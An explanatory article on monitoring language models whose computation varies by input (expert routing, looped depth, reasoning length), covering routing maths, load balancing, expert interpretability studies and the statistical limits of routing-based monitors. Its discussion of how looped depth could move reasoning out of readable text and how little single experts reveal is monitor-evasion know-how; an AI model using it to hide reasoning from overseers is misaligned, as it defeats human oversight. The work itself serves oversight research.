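# Monitoring AI models that vary their computation by input: expert routing, depth and reasoning length

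## How a model varies its computation from one input to the next

A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. In the simplest designs, it performs the same operations on every piece. Many recent models instead run different parts of their network depending on the input, run the same parts more or fewer times, or write more or less reasoning before the answer. Developers introduced these variations to save computing power or to raise accuracy. Anyone with access to the running model can record them.

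Someone overseeing such a model needs to know whether the traces can serve as a warning, for instance because a harmful request or a deceptive answer sends the computation down an unusual path. They also need to know whether the same flexibility can hide reasoning by moving it from readable text into internal numbers that nobody can read. Both answers depend on exactly what varies from input to input and what stays fixed.

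The usual term for these variations is "choice", which means only that a learned function gives different results for different inputs.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Language models take in and produce text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then transforms each token's vector separately.

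A token's hidden state is its vector between one layer and the next. Attention mixes context into this vector, so the word "bank" has different hidden states in a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download their parameters, the numbers that training has set. The smaller model has 24 layers and the larger has 36. In both, each hidden state is a list of 2,880 numbers. Research on routing often uses these models because outside researchers can run them on their own machines and examine their internal computation.

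### Which experts run

A dense model uses all its feed-forward parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward part with many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and adds a small function, the router, that picks a few of them for each token. *MoRE* (Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà, 2026) describes this as the dominant design for frontier language models, the most capable models of the day. The design is attractive because the total number of parameters, and with it the amount the model can memorise, grows much faster than the computation needed to process each token.

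The router is tiny, but it determines which of the other parameters the model uses. In one model that *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) examines, the router holds 0.018% of the parameters.

Routing takes four steps. Write $x$ for the token's hidden state and $N$ for the number of experts in the layer. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix $W$ with one row per expert, which gives each expert a score:

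$$z = Wx$$

A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

The router keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Call that set $T$. Only those experts run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what they produce:

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(x)$$

Here $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is its final weight. The model adds $y$ back to the hidden state and moves on to the next layer, which has its own experts and router. Real code adds small refinements. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2026) describes OpenAI's reference code for gpt-oss-20b, where the layer first rescales the hidden state and the router adds a learned constant to each expert's score.

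For example, a layer might have four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and $k=2$. The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 12.12. Dividing each by that sum gives softmax weights of about 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. Only experts 1 and 2 run for this token.

Some models then renormalise the surviving weights, rescaling them to add up to 1. In the example, 0.61 and 0.22 become 0.73 and 0.27. According to OpenAI's model card, the gpt-oss models apply a softmax over only the selected experts, which gives the same result. *OpenMoE* (2024) describes a model that keeps the original weights, and the general formula in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) also keeps them. Without renormalisation, the two weights in the example add up to only 0.83, so the layer contributes less whenever the router spreads its weight over many experts.

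*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another current variant, in which the router replaces the softmax with a sigmoid and then normalises the results. A sigmoid maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, independently of the other scores. With the example's numbers, this would give weights of 0.55 and 0.45. All three variants select experts 1 and 2 here, because neither function changes the order of the scores. But the weights differ considerably, so anyone who logs them needs to know which formula each model uses before comparing records across models.

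The log should also include the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest rejected one, which Wong and colleagues call the margin. In the example, it is 1.0 minus 0.5, or 0.5. When the margin is close to zero, a swap of one expert for another means very little, because a trivial change in the hidden state or rounding in the hardware can cause it.

A token's route is the list of experts that run for it, in one layer or across all of them. Even in a small model that is a fair amount of data for each token:

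| Model | Layers with a router | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Selections per token, all layers | Parameters active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | 96 | 3.6 of 20.9 billion |
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 128 | 4 | 144 | 5.1 of 116.8 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 896 | 16 | 1,472 | 104 billion of 2.8 trillion |

The last row comes from *Kimi K3*, the model card of a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 also has two shared experts. These run for every token, so the fact that they ran gives no information about the input. Dense layers have no router, so they give no routing information either. Kimi K3 has one dense layer. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), the first three layers are dense in both mixture-of-experts models of the K2-Horizon family.

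### The place varies and the amount does not

It is tempting to read expert routing as a measure of effort, as if a hard token called up more of the network than an easy one. In ordinary top-$k$ routing this is wrong. Wong and colleagues write the cost of one such layer, per token, in a form equivalent to

$$C_e \, k \, h \, w + C_r \, N \, h$$

where $h$ is the length of the hidden state, $w$ is the width of an expert, and $C_e$ and $C_r$ are constants that count arithmetic operations. The first term is the cost of running $k$ experts and the second is the cost of scoring all $N$ of them. The designers set every one of these quantities before training, and the token $x$ appears nowhere in the formula. A token from a nursery rhyme and a token from a piece of malware cost the same. Only the place where the work happens differs, so a monitor of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model can learn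 something from which experts ran and nothing from how many.

In some expert-routing systems, however, the amount of processing varies from token to token. Some training systems cap how many tokens an expert may take and drop the excess, so the dropped tokens get less processing. In a design called expert choice, each expert picks a fixed number of tokens, so the number of experts that process a given token can range from none to several. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, explains that expert choice has not displaced top-$k$ routing in text-generating models because it needs a whole batch of tokens to compare, which a model that writes one token at a time does not naturally have.

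### Load balancing

Training influences routing through a second pressure besides improving prediction, which makes a route a less clear record of what a token is about than it might otherwise be.

Without intervention, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Those experts then get most of the training, so they improve and receive even more tokens, while the rest stay nearly useless. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) calls this failure routing collapse. It also wastes hardware, because developers usually spread the experts over many chips, and the whole system has to wait for the busiest chip.

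The classic remedy is a penalty during training, the load-balancing loss. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give it as

$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert $i$ and $P_i$ is the average softmax weight that the expert receives. With four experts and one expert per token, a perfectly even spread gives a loss of 1. If every token goes to the same expert with full weight, the loss is 4. Training therefore pushes towards an even spread, and nothing in the formula refers to what the tokens mean.

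How much this distorts the routes depends heavily on the set of tokens over which the system computes $f_i$. Large training runs split each batch into small pieces, one per group of chips, and a piece may hold only a handful of documents. Most open-source training software computed the loss within each piece. If a piece contains only code, the loss still pushes the router to spread that code evenly over all the experts.

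Qiu and colleagues compared this practice with balancing over the whole batch. When they balanced over the small pieces, no expert's selection frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics text, and the frequencies varied little between subjects. With whole-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Balancing over more text also improved the models. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, widening the balancing set from 4 sequences to 512 raised the score on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, from 41.6% to 43.5%.

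A larger set is also less noisy, which might have explained the gain. To check, the team drew random samples from across the whole batch, each as small as the original pieces. These worked almost as well as the full batch, so the gain came mainly from the variety of the text. Lasy and colleagues use the same mechanism to argue that training can split one subject across many experts and group unrelated subjects in one.

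Newer models often balance by a different route. They add a correction to each expert's score before the top-$k$ selection, lowering it for busy experts and raising it for idle ones. In the notation of *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), with the letters changed to match those above, the router selects the top $k$ values of $z_i + b_i$, and after each training step the correction changes by

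$$b_i \leftarrow b_i - \epsilon \,(A_i - L)$$

where $A_i$ is the number of tokens that expert $i$ received, $L$ is the number it would receive under a perfectly even spread, and $\epsilon$ sets the size of the step.

In the four-expert example, if expert 2 has been busy and expert 3 idle, so that their corrections are −0.3 and +0.3, the selection scores become 2.0, 0.7, 0.8 and −1.0, and experts 1 and 3 run. The token is the same, but demand from other tokens has changed which experts process it. In Beam's version, the correction affects only selection, and the final weights still come from the uncorrected scores. An overseer who records the selected experts and the uncorrected scores can identify such cases, because without the correction no expert would be selected over one with a higher score.

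Kimi K3 uses a related method, Quantile Balancing. According to its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Quantile Balancing derives the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, so developers have one less setting to tune. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) classes the method as another way of computing the corrections.

Beam's developers combined these methods, using score corrections along with a loss that balances expert use within each sequence. They gave that loss a relatively high weight to keep the experts evenly used on unfamiliar data. If Qiu and colleagues are right, this should spread a single document's tokens across more experts than its subject alone would. Two models with the same number of experts may therefore differ greatly in how much can be learned from their routes, because of differences in their training code.

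### How many layers or passes run

Depth is the number of layers a token goes through before the model produces output. In a standard transformer, it is the same for every token. A looped model, also called a recurrent-depth model, runs the same layers several times, and each run is called a pass. In a 2026 article, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language-model design, uses Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model, as the simple case. It sends each token through 22 layers and then through the same 22 again, so it does 44 layers' worth of computation but stores parameters for only 22.

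Nanbeige makes two passes through its repeated layers for every input, so a monitor can't learn anything about a particular input from the number of passes. The number is informative only in designs where it can differ between tokens, for example because a learned exit gate stops the passes early for some of them. In those designs, if the software actually skips the remaining passes, the amount of computation changes, not just where it happens. A token that gets four passes uses about twice as much computation in the repeated layers as a token that gets two.

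Depth also affects concealment in a way that expert routing does not. Each extra pass adds a step of computation that builds on the previous one, and the intermediate results are hidden states, with no text produced between passes.

### How much reasoning the model writes

Written reasoning, usually called chain of thought, is the text a model produces before its answer. In an example from Raschka, a model asked for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21 first tries 5 and 5, finds that the product is 25, and then tries 3 and 7. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the text serves as a scratch pad. Each token also passes through the layers separately, so total computation grows with reasoning length, the number of tokens written.

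Reasoning length varies widely. OpenAI reports in its model card that gpt-oss-20b averages more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels (low, medium and high), which a user sets with a line in the instructions such as "Reasoning: low". Moving from low to high raised the larger model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems from 56.3% to 95.8% without tools.

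Reasoning length depends on at least the operator's effort setting, which changes the average, and the problem, which causes variation around that average. A monitor that treats an unusually long or short chain of thought as a sign of trouble needs to account for the setting, or it will mostly detect which customers chose high effort.

The effort setting also affects which experts run. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) compares the gpt-oss models at the three effort levels, which share the same parameters and router and differ only in the instruction line that sets the level. The fixed markers that open the final answer are identical at all three levels, but the experts that run there still differ. This is because the router works from hidden states, which the changed instruction had altered, and not from the visible token. Routes therefore give a monitor information about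 context that the current token does not show, though some of that context is as harmless as an effort setting.

### Which current models do which

Developers have confirmed much about how open-weight models work, and anyone who downloads the weights can check it. Kimi K3 uses expert routing and always writes reasoning, at a low, high or maximum level. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as the same model after much more extensive later-stage training. The gpt-oss models combine expert routing with adjustable reasoning. Expert routing is common but not universal, and K2-Horizon comes in both dense and mixture-of-experts versions. Nanbeige is openly a looped model, but it uses a fixed number of passes.

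Closed models are harder to describe from outside because customers cannot see which experts an input is routed to or how many passes it makes through the layers. Many of these models do publicly offer adjustable reasoning. Moonshot AI's comparison tables, for example, list Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at their "max" setting. The Information, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. Raschka thinks this is highly likely, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

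### Monitors and how to score them

A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that examines a model's text, actions or internal records for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from the material it sees. It depends on the model, the monitor, the material and the property. For example, a chain of thought might make cheating on a programming test easy to spot without revealing a political slant.

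Text is the most familiar material for monitoring a model. A monitor can also use pass counts, reasoning lengths and routing records, which log routes token by token or sum them over a request. Hidden states contain the most information but are the hardest to interpret. Researchers usually analyze them with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal states. To build a probe for deception, a researcher collects hidden states from many honest and many deceptive answers and fits a formula, often just a weighted sum of the numbers, that gives high values for the deceptive ones. The same kind of classifier can take a routing record as its input.

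Most detectors of this sort produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold that someone has to set. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also produces more false positives, which are alarms about something harmless. A single accuracy figure is therefore of little use without the threshold at which it was measured.

AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the ranking. It is the chance that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

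A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless as an alarm, because misbehaviour is rare. If a service handles a million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, a detector that catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 90 real ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred would be genuine. Whether that is tolerable depends on what an alert triggers. That many alerts would overwhelm a small team of human reviewers, but another model could check them using little compute.

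The figure also depends on which negative cases a researcher picks. A detector for chemical-weapons requests may score close to 1.0 against requests for poems and far lower against chemistry homework. Only the comparison with homework shows whether the detector detects anything more specific than chemistry.

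## Explaining why a router chooses an expert

A routing record might show that expert 2 ran in layer 12 and expert 17 in layer 13. An overseer can use this to judge what a model is processing only if someone has worked out which kinds of text the router sends to each expert. The word "expert" suggests a simple division by subject, with one expert handling medicine, another law and another computer code.

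### Two accounts of specialisation

Lasy and colleagues call this easy answer the domain specialisation hypothesis and propose a rival, the superposed specialisation hypothesis. Both start from the fact that text contains far more fine-grained categories, which the paper calls micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so several micro-domains have to share each expert. Medical text alone includes anatomy, diseases and procedures. Under the first hypothesis, the micro-domains that share an expert are related, so the expert covers one coherent subject, while under the second they are mostly unrelated. One expert in the study, for example, ran both for instructions to a C compiler and for spices and herbs.

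If the domain account is right, an overseer can infer roughly what the text is about from a single active expert, but if the superposed account is right, that expert only narrows the text down to a long list of unrelated possibilities.

Early searches for experts that specialize in a domain mostly failed. The 2024 paper on Mixtral, an open-weight model with eight experts per layer, compared routing across sources such as scientific papers and code, and found little difference by topic. Lasy and colleagues repeated that analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. A value of 1 means that the two shares are equal. A few experts had high values for code or scientific papers, but most values were close to 1.

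This is evidence against domain experts only if the router's domains match the sources. A router could divide text in a way that no label in the dataset captures. RouterInterp, a method from the same team, avoids this problem by taking its categories from the model's hidden states.

### Breaking a hidden state into features

Few of the numbers in a hidden state correspond to a recognisable concept on their own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than the hidden state has numbers by giving each concept its own pattern across many of them, with some overlap between patterns.

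A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that tries to recover these patterns. It turns the hidden state $x$ into a much longer list $u$, keeps only the $s$ largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from what is left:

$$u = \text{Top}_s\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,u + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimize the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. Each entry of $u$ is called a feature. Because only a few can be active at once, many features match something a person can name, such as words for bruises. For gpt-oss-20b, Lasy and colleagues used existing autoencoders with 131,072 features, of which 64 or 128 are active per token. They also studied OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that runs 8 of 64 experts per layer, and trained autoencoders for it with 32,768 features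 and 32 active.

They first checked whether the features predict routing at all. For each expert, they trained a simple classifier that takes a token's active features and predicts whether the expert runs. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" predictions that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that the classifier catches):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

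In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the average F1 was 0.73. A lookup table based on the current token scored 0.30, and one that also used the previous token scored 0.36. Always predicting that an expert runs would score about 0.22, since each expert runs for about one token in eight.

The result varied by layer, from 0.44 in layer 16, where the autoencoder rebuilds the hidden state least accurately, to 0.79 in layer 20. The router's scores are weighted sums of the hidden state, so a classifier with full access to the router's input could in principle predict its choices almost perfectly. The autoencoder loses some of that input. It also takes the hidden state from before the layer's attention step, while the router takes it from after. So 0.73 measures how much of the routing these features capture, and routing itself is more predictable.

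The router's choice depends on more than one feature. When the team kept only the strongest feature for each token in layer 20, F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.28.

### From features to a written explanation

RouterInterp then turns the features into a description of each expert, in four steps.

It starts by finding the features that push the router towards the expert. The method uses a version of the margin for one expert: its score minus the score it has to beat to be among the top $k$. In the earlier example with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0 and two experts per token, expert 3 has to beat 1.0, so its margin is −0.5. Expert 2 has to beat 0.5, so its margin is +0.5. For each active feature, the method estimates how much the margin would fall without it. Calling that estimate $c$, and counting negative values as zero, the feature's score for the expert is

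$$S = \text{average of } c \text{ when the expert runs} \;-\; \text{average of } c \text{ when it does not}$$

The subtraction removes features that support the expert about equally whether or not the router chooses it. The method assigns each feature to at most one expert and keeps the top 45 features for each expert.

Next, for each feature, it collects one set of passages where the feature is active and the expert runs, and another where the feature is active but the expert does not run. A feature alone rarely determines the routing, and comparing the two sets shows what else about the context is needed.

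A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then reads the passages, grouped by feature, and writes a single description of when the expert runs. Its description for expert 2 in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b listed injuries and medical conditions ("bruised", "blister"), code and other technical writing, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes and resistors.

Finally, a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, tests the description on 100 new passages per expert. The expert runs in 15 of them and not in the other 85. Luna receives the description and each passage with some tokens highlighted, and rates the match from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as a prediction that the expert ran. To check Luna's ratings, two people rated 150 examples of the same kind. They agreed with each other 81% of the time and with Luna 86%.

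The descriptions had an average F1 of 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while lists of each expert's most frequent tokens scored 0.30 and 0.34. Always answering "yes" would score 0.26, so token lists are almost no help in predicting when an expert in gpt-oss-20b runs. A good part of the gain comes from the sparse autoencoder, since the descriptions scored 0.42 when the language model saw full passages without the grouping by feature.

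### How scattered one expert's features are

To decide between the two accounts, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert and had a language model describe each feature. They sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters each expert's features fell into. Under the strict form of the domain account, each expert's features would fall into one cluster. The average was 11.3 clusters in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

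If the 20 features were a random draw from 50 clusters of equal size, the expected count would be

$$50 \times \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

The team interprets the gap between 11.3 and 16.6 as a sign that experts keep some thematic coherence. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against the domain account, because 16.6 is the highest value that chance can give. Real clusters differ in size, so random draws land in the big ones repeatedly, which lowers the chance value. If 10 of the 50 clusters held 70% of the features, chance would give about 13.

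Predicting exactly one cluster is also a strict version of the domain account, because with about 50 clusters, a real medical expert might have features in separate clusters for anatomy, drugs and hospitals. But it is hard to explain 11 clusters out of a possible 20, along with pairings such as bruises and diodes, as one subject split into too many clusters.

### Why unrelated features might share an expert

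Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect this scatter. The first is that features sharing neurons interfere with each other when both are active, which matters little if they are rarely active together. Training should therefore push the router to send unlike material to the same expert.

The paper does not test this argument directly, and the cluster counts give it little support. If routers actively kept related micro-domains apart, each expert's features should be at least as scattered as a random draw. The measured scatter is lower than chance would produce with equal-sized clusters, so it could exceed chance only if cluster sizes were very uneven.

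The other reason is load balancing, which splits subjects up across experts when training balances over only a few documents at a time. The evidence for this reason is much better and includes the comparison by Qiu and colleagues described earlier. They suggest that such narrow balancing also partly explains the Mixtral result.

Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested the same idea in a setting where the right answer is easier to define. They trained small models on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and ran four per token, so every language could have four experts to itself. They measured routing purity, which is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over all experts. An expert with an even mix of the eight languages would score 0.125, and one that handled only Thai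 would score 1. Balancing over more text let the models reach higher purity while still using all the experts about equally. The choice of balancing method made little difference.

In another experiment that bears on interference, Falke and colleagues replaced part of the learned routing with fixed rules that sent each language to its own experts. When they applied the rules only to the half of the tokens most clearly tied to one language, the model predicted text better than any model with fully learned routing. When they applied the rules to every token, including digits and punctuation, it did worst of all. So experts with a coherent domain can do better than the mixture that learned routing produces, at least for tokens that belong to a domain. However, the setting favours this result because there were eight languages and eight groups of experts, whereas the interference argument concerns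 cases where categories far outnumber experts.

The scatter inside gpt-oss-20b may therefore come largely from how OpenAI trained it, but nobody outside the company can check, since OpenAI has not reported even the batch size. Even knowing the final settings might not be enough. Qiu and colleagues switched one model from narrow to wide balancing after a tenth of its training, and it still predicted text less well at the end than a model trained with wide balancing from the start. They attribute this to routers settling early. An overseer should therefore not assume they can tell much from descriptions of one model's experts about how specialised another model's experts are.

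### Experts as specialists in small tasks

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They argue that people can interpret experts directly, without a sparse autoencoder, because each one specialises in a narrow task. Their examples include an expert in OLMoE that closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B that deals with the administrative geography of Iran.

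Part of their evidence comes from probes trained to recognise 58 concepts, such as verbs or code comments, from a small number of neurons in an expert or in a dense model's feed-forward layer. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often did nearly as well as 64, while dense models needed more. This held even when OLMoE was compared with a dense relative that has seven times as many active parameters. However, they picked the best layer and expert for each concept, so the result shows only that a neuron that cleanly tracks the concept exists somewhere in the model. A single expert could still hold such neurons for many unrelated concepts.

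Labels for whole experts give more direct evidence. Herbst and colleagues found the passages where each expert changed the hidden state most, measured as its routing weight times the size of its output. They gave a language model 20 of these passages, along with the words that the expert's output made more likely, and it wrote a one-sentence label. A scorer then used the label to try to distinguish 10 more of the expert's strongest passages from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

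That test is much easier than RouterInterp's. It has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" scores 0.67. The positive examples are also extreme, since they are the 40 strongest passages from a search of 2 million tokens. An OLMoE expert would process about 250,000 of those tokens if all experts were used equally.

Lasy and colleagues ran the same labelling method through their own test:

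| | Lasy and colleagues | Herbst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models with explained experts (experts per layer) | gpt-oss-20b (32), OLMoE-1B-7B (64) | OLMoE-1B-7B (64), ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B (66, two of them shared), Qwen3-30B-A3B (128) |
| Form of explanation | One description that can list many separate uses | One sentence |
| Positive examples | Passages where the expert runs | Passages where the expert has its strongest effect |
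| Positive and negative examples per expert | 15 and 85 | 10 and 10 |
| F1 from always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| F1 of the one-sentence labels | 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.31 on OLMoE | Above 0.8 for most experts |
| F1 of RouterInterp | 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b, 0.60 on OLMoE | Not tested |

On OLMoE, which both teams studied, the one-sentence labels did worse than a list of frequent tokens. For 19% of the experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. Some of the drop comes from a stricter scorer, which didn't count word overlap alone as a match, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using ordinary examples.

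The two papers agree that experts do not cover broad subjects such as biology, and they more or less agree that one expert can do several things. Herbst and colleagues explicitly say they do not claim that each expert handles a single concept. The papers disagree about how well one sentence can describe an expert. A sentence can often describe what the expert's strongest effects have in common, but it usually fails to describe when the expert runs. A routing record consists mostly of ordinary activations, so RouterInterp's test is closer to an overseer's problem. An overseer who also logged the size of each expert's output could pick out the strong activations, where short labels are more likely to be accurate.

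The two teams' findings might really conflict, given the expert counts of the models they studied. Herbst and colleagues got their best labels on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs only 8 of its 128 experts, and they expect experts to become easier to interpret as models use a smaller fraction of them. RouterInterp has no results for models with more than 64 experts per layer. Neither team examined a model with close to as many experts as Kimi K3, which has 896.

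Both could also be right about the same expert, because tokens on unrelated subjects might need the same operation. One of the labels that failed described an OLMoE expert as completing common abbreviations, because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e." The same expert also turned "An" into "Answers" and "j" into "jungle", and added the colon after the drive letter in file paths. These examples share no topic, but in each one the expert continues a short fragment. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by content or by the processing they need.

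Herbst and colleagues offer two further tests of the task view, but both are weaker than they look. In one, they wrote new sentences to fit an expert's label and checked whether the expert ran and favoured the expected word. It usually did. On sentences written for other experts, the expert did not run in 80% of cases, which they count as confirmation. But OLMoE runs only 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so an average expert does not run on 87.5% of tokens anyway, and only the results on matching sentences count as evidence.

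In the other test, they sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups and measured how far each expert differed from its layer's average. In late layers, the words that experts promoted were most distinctive under the finest grouping, which the team takes as proof that experts perform narrow tasks. But a finer grouping tends to raise such a score automatically, because it shows differences that a coarser one averages out.

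### Tracing a routing decision to earlier layers

Both methods describe the text on which an expert runs. *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which parts of the model produced the expert's score.

Their method relies on the way transformers build hidden states. Each layer adds its output to what is already there, so the router's input is a sum: the token's initial vector $e$, plus the outputs $a_l$ of the attention parts so far, plus the outputs $m_l$ of the earlier mixture-of-experts parts. The model divides the sum by a number $r$ to keep its size steady. An expert's score is the product of this input with the expert's row $w_i$ of the router matrix, so the score splits into the same pieces (leaving out a learned rescaling of each coordinate):

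$$z_i = \frac{1}{r}\Big(w_i \cdot e + \sum_l w_i \cdot a_l + \sum_l w_i \cdot m_l\Big)$$

A component that adds the same amount to every expert's score doesn't affect routing, because the ranking stays the same. Li and colleagues therefore measure a component's influence by the variance of its contributions across the experts in a layer. In the four-expert example, a component that adds 3 to every score has zero variance. One that adds 0.6 to expert 3 alone raises that expert's score from 0.5 to 1.1, above expert 2's, and changes the router's choice.

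They applied this to OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using short passages of web text. The token's own vector strongly influenced routing in the first two layers, but its influence then faded quickly. Its contributions fell into groups by part of speech, so routes in the earliest layers probably reflect grammar more than meaning. In later layers, the outputs of earlier experts usually had more influence than attention. The first token of a passage behaved differently from the others, so anyone averaging routes over a request should consider leaving it out.

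A few experts influenced routing far beyond the next layer. In OLMoE, the clearest case was expert 9 in layer 1 (counting layers from 0). Deleting its contributions to later routers changed the ranking of the selected experts in layers 5, 10 and 15 much more than deleting those of any other expert in layer 1. Further deletions showed that expert 9 triggers expert 14 in layer 4, and that each needs the other to have its full effect.

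Across all the experts in layer 1, variance and the measured change in ranking had a rank correlation between 0.58 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The decomposition is therefore a reasonable guide to which components matter, and an analyst can confirm that a component matters by deleting it. To learn what a component's contribution means, the analyst would still need features or passages.

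Because of the long-range links, entries in a routing record may not be independent. If expert 9 in layer 1 helps determine which experts run in layers 5, 10 and 15, the entries for those later layers partly reflect the layer 1 choice. Counting them as separate evidence would make an alarm look better supported than it is.

### What one active expert tells an overseer

RouterInterp tests how well a description of an expert predicts when that expert runs. An overseer instead sees which expert ran and infers what the text is like. The published averages for gpt-oss-20b, a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, can be used to estimate roughly how well the description supports that inference. A recall of 0.64 means that about 9.6 of the 15 passages where the expert runs match the description. A precision of 0.47 means that about 20.4 passages match in total, so about 10.8 of the 85 passages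 where the expert does not run also match. The text therefore fits the description about 64% of the time when the expert runs, compared with about 13% when it does not.

That fivefold difference is informative, but it still leaves a long list of possible subjects. If expert 2 in layer 12 runs, the text may concern an injury, a piece of code, a brand name or a diode, and in about a third of cases the description won't fit.

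Even a perfect description would not get around a limit set by arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a topic once an expert has run is

$$P(\text{topic} \mid \text{expert ran}) = \frac{P(\text{expert ran} \mid \text{topic})}{P(\text{expert ran})} \times P(\text{topic})$$

Seeing an expert run multiplies the probability of a topic by the share of that topic's tokens that use the expert, divided by the share of all tokens that use it. The first share cannot exceed 1. If load balancing has worked, the second is about $k/N$, where $k$ of the $N$ experts run for each token. The multiplier is therefore at most about $N/k$, which is 8 for gpt-oss-20b, 32 for gpt-oss-120b and 56 for Kimi K3. If one token in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and one expert in gpt-oss-20b runs for every such token, at least 9,992 of every 10,000 tokens that the expert processes would still be about something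 else.

The activation of a single expert can therefore help decide what to look at next, but it is not enough evidence to raise an alarm about a rare kind of request. Stronger evidence would have to come from combinations of experts, either within a layer or along the whole route.

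## Testing what routing patterns across layers and tasks show

Lasy and colleagues' RouterInterp descriptions each cover a single expert, but processing a request involves many expert selections. OLMoE selects 8 experts for each token in each of its 16 layers, so 100 tokens produce 12,800 selections. Patterns across all of these selections might reveal things that no single expert can.

### Counting experts over a whole request

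The simplest approach is to count how often each expert runs. Avinash (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, turns the counts into a routing signature. If expert $i$ in layer $l$ runs $A_{l,i}$ times during a request, its entry in the signature is

$$s_{l,i} = \frac{A_{l,i}}{\sum_j A_{l,j}}$$

For a request of 50 tokens, the router makes 400 selections in each OLMoE layer, so an expert that runs for 20 of the tokens gets an entry of 20/400, or 0.05. If all experts were used equally, each entry would be 1/64, or about 0.016. The full signature has 1,024 entries, one for each expert in each layer.

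Avinash computed signatures for 80 prompts, 20 each asking for code, mathematics, stories and facts. A simple classifier using only the signatures correctly categorized 92.5% of prompts it had not trained on, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Load balancing alone could not produce this result, because real signatures were more similar within a category, and less similar across categories, than signatures simulated with random, balanced routing.

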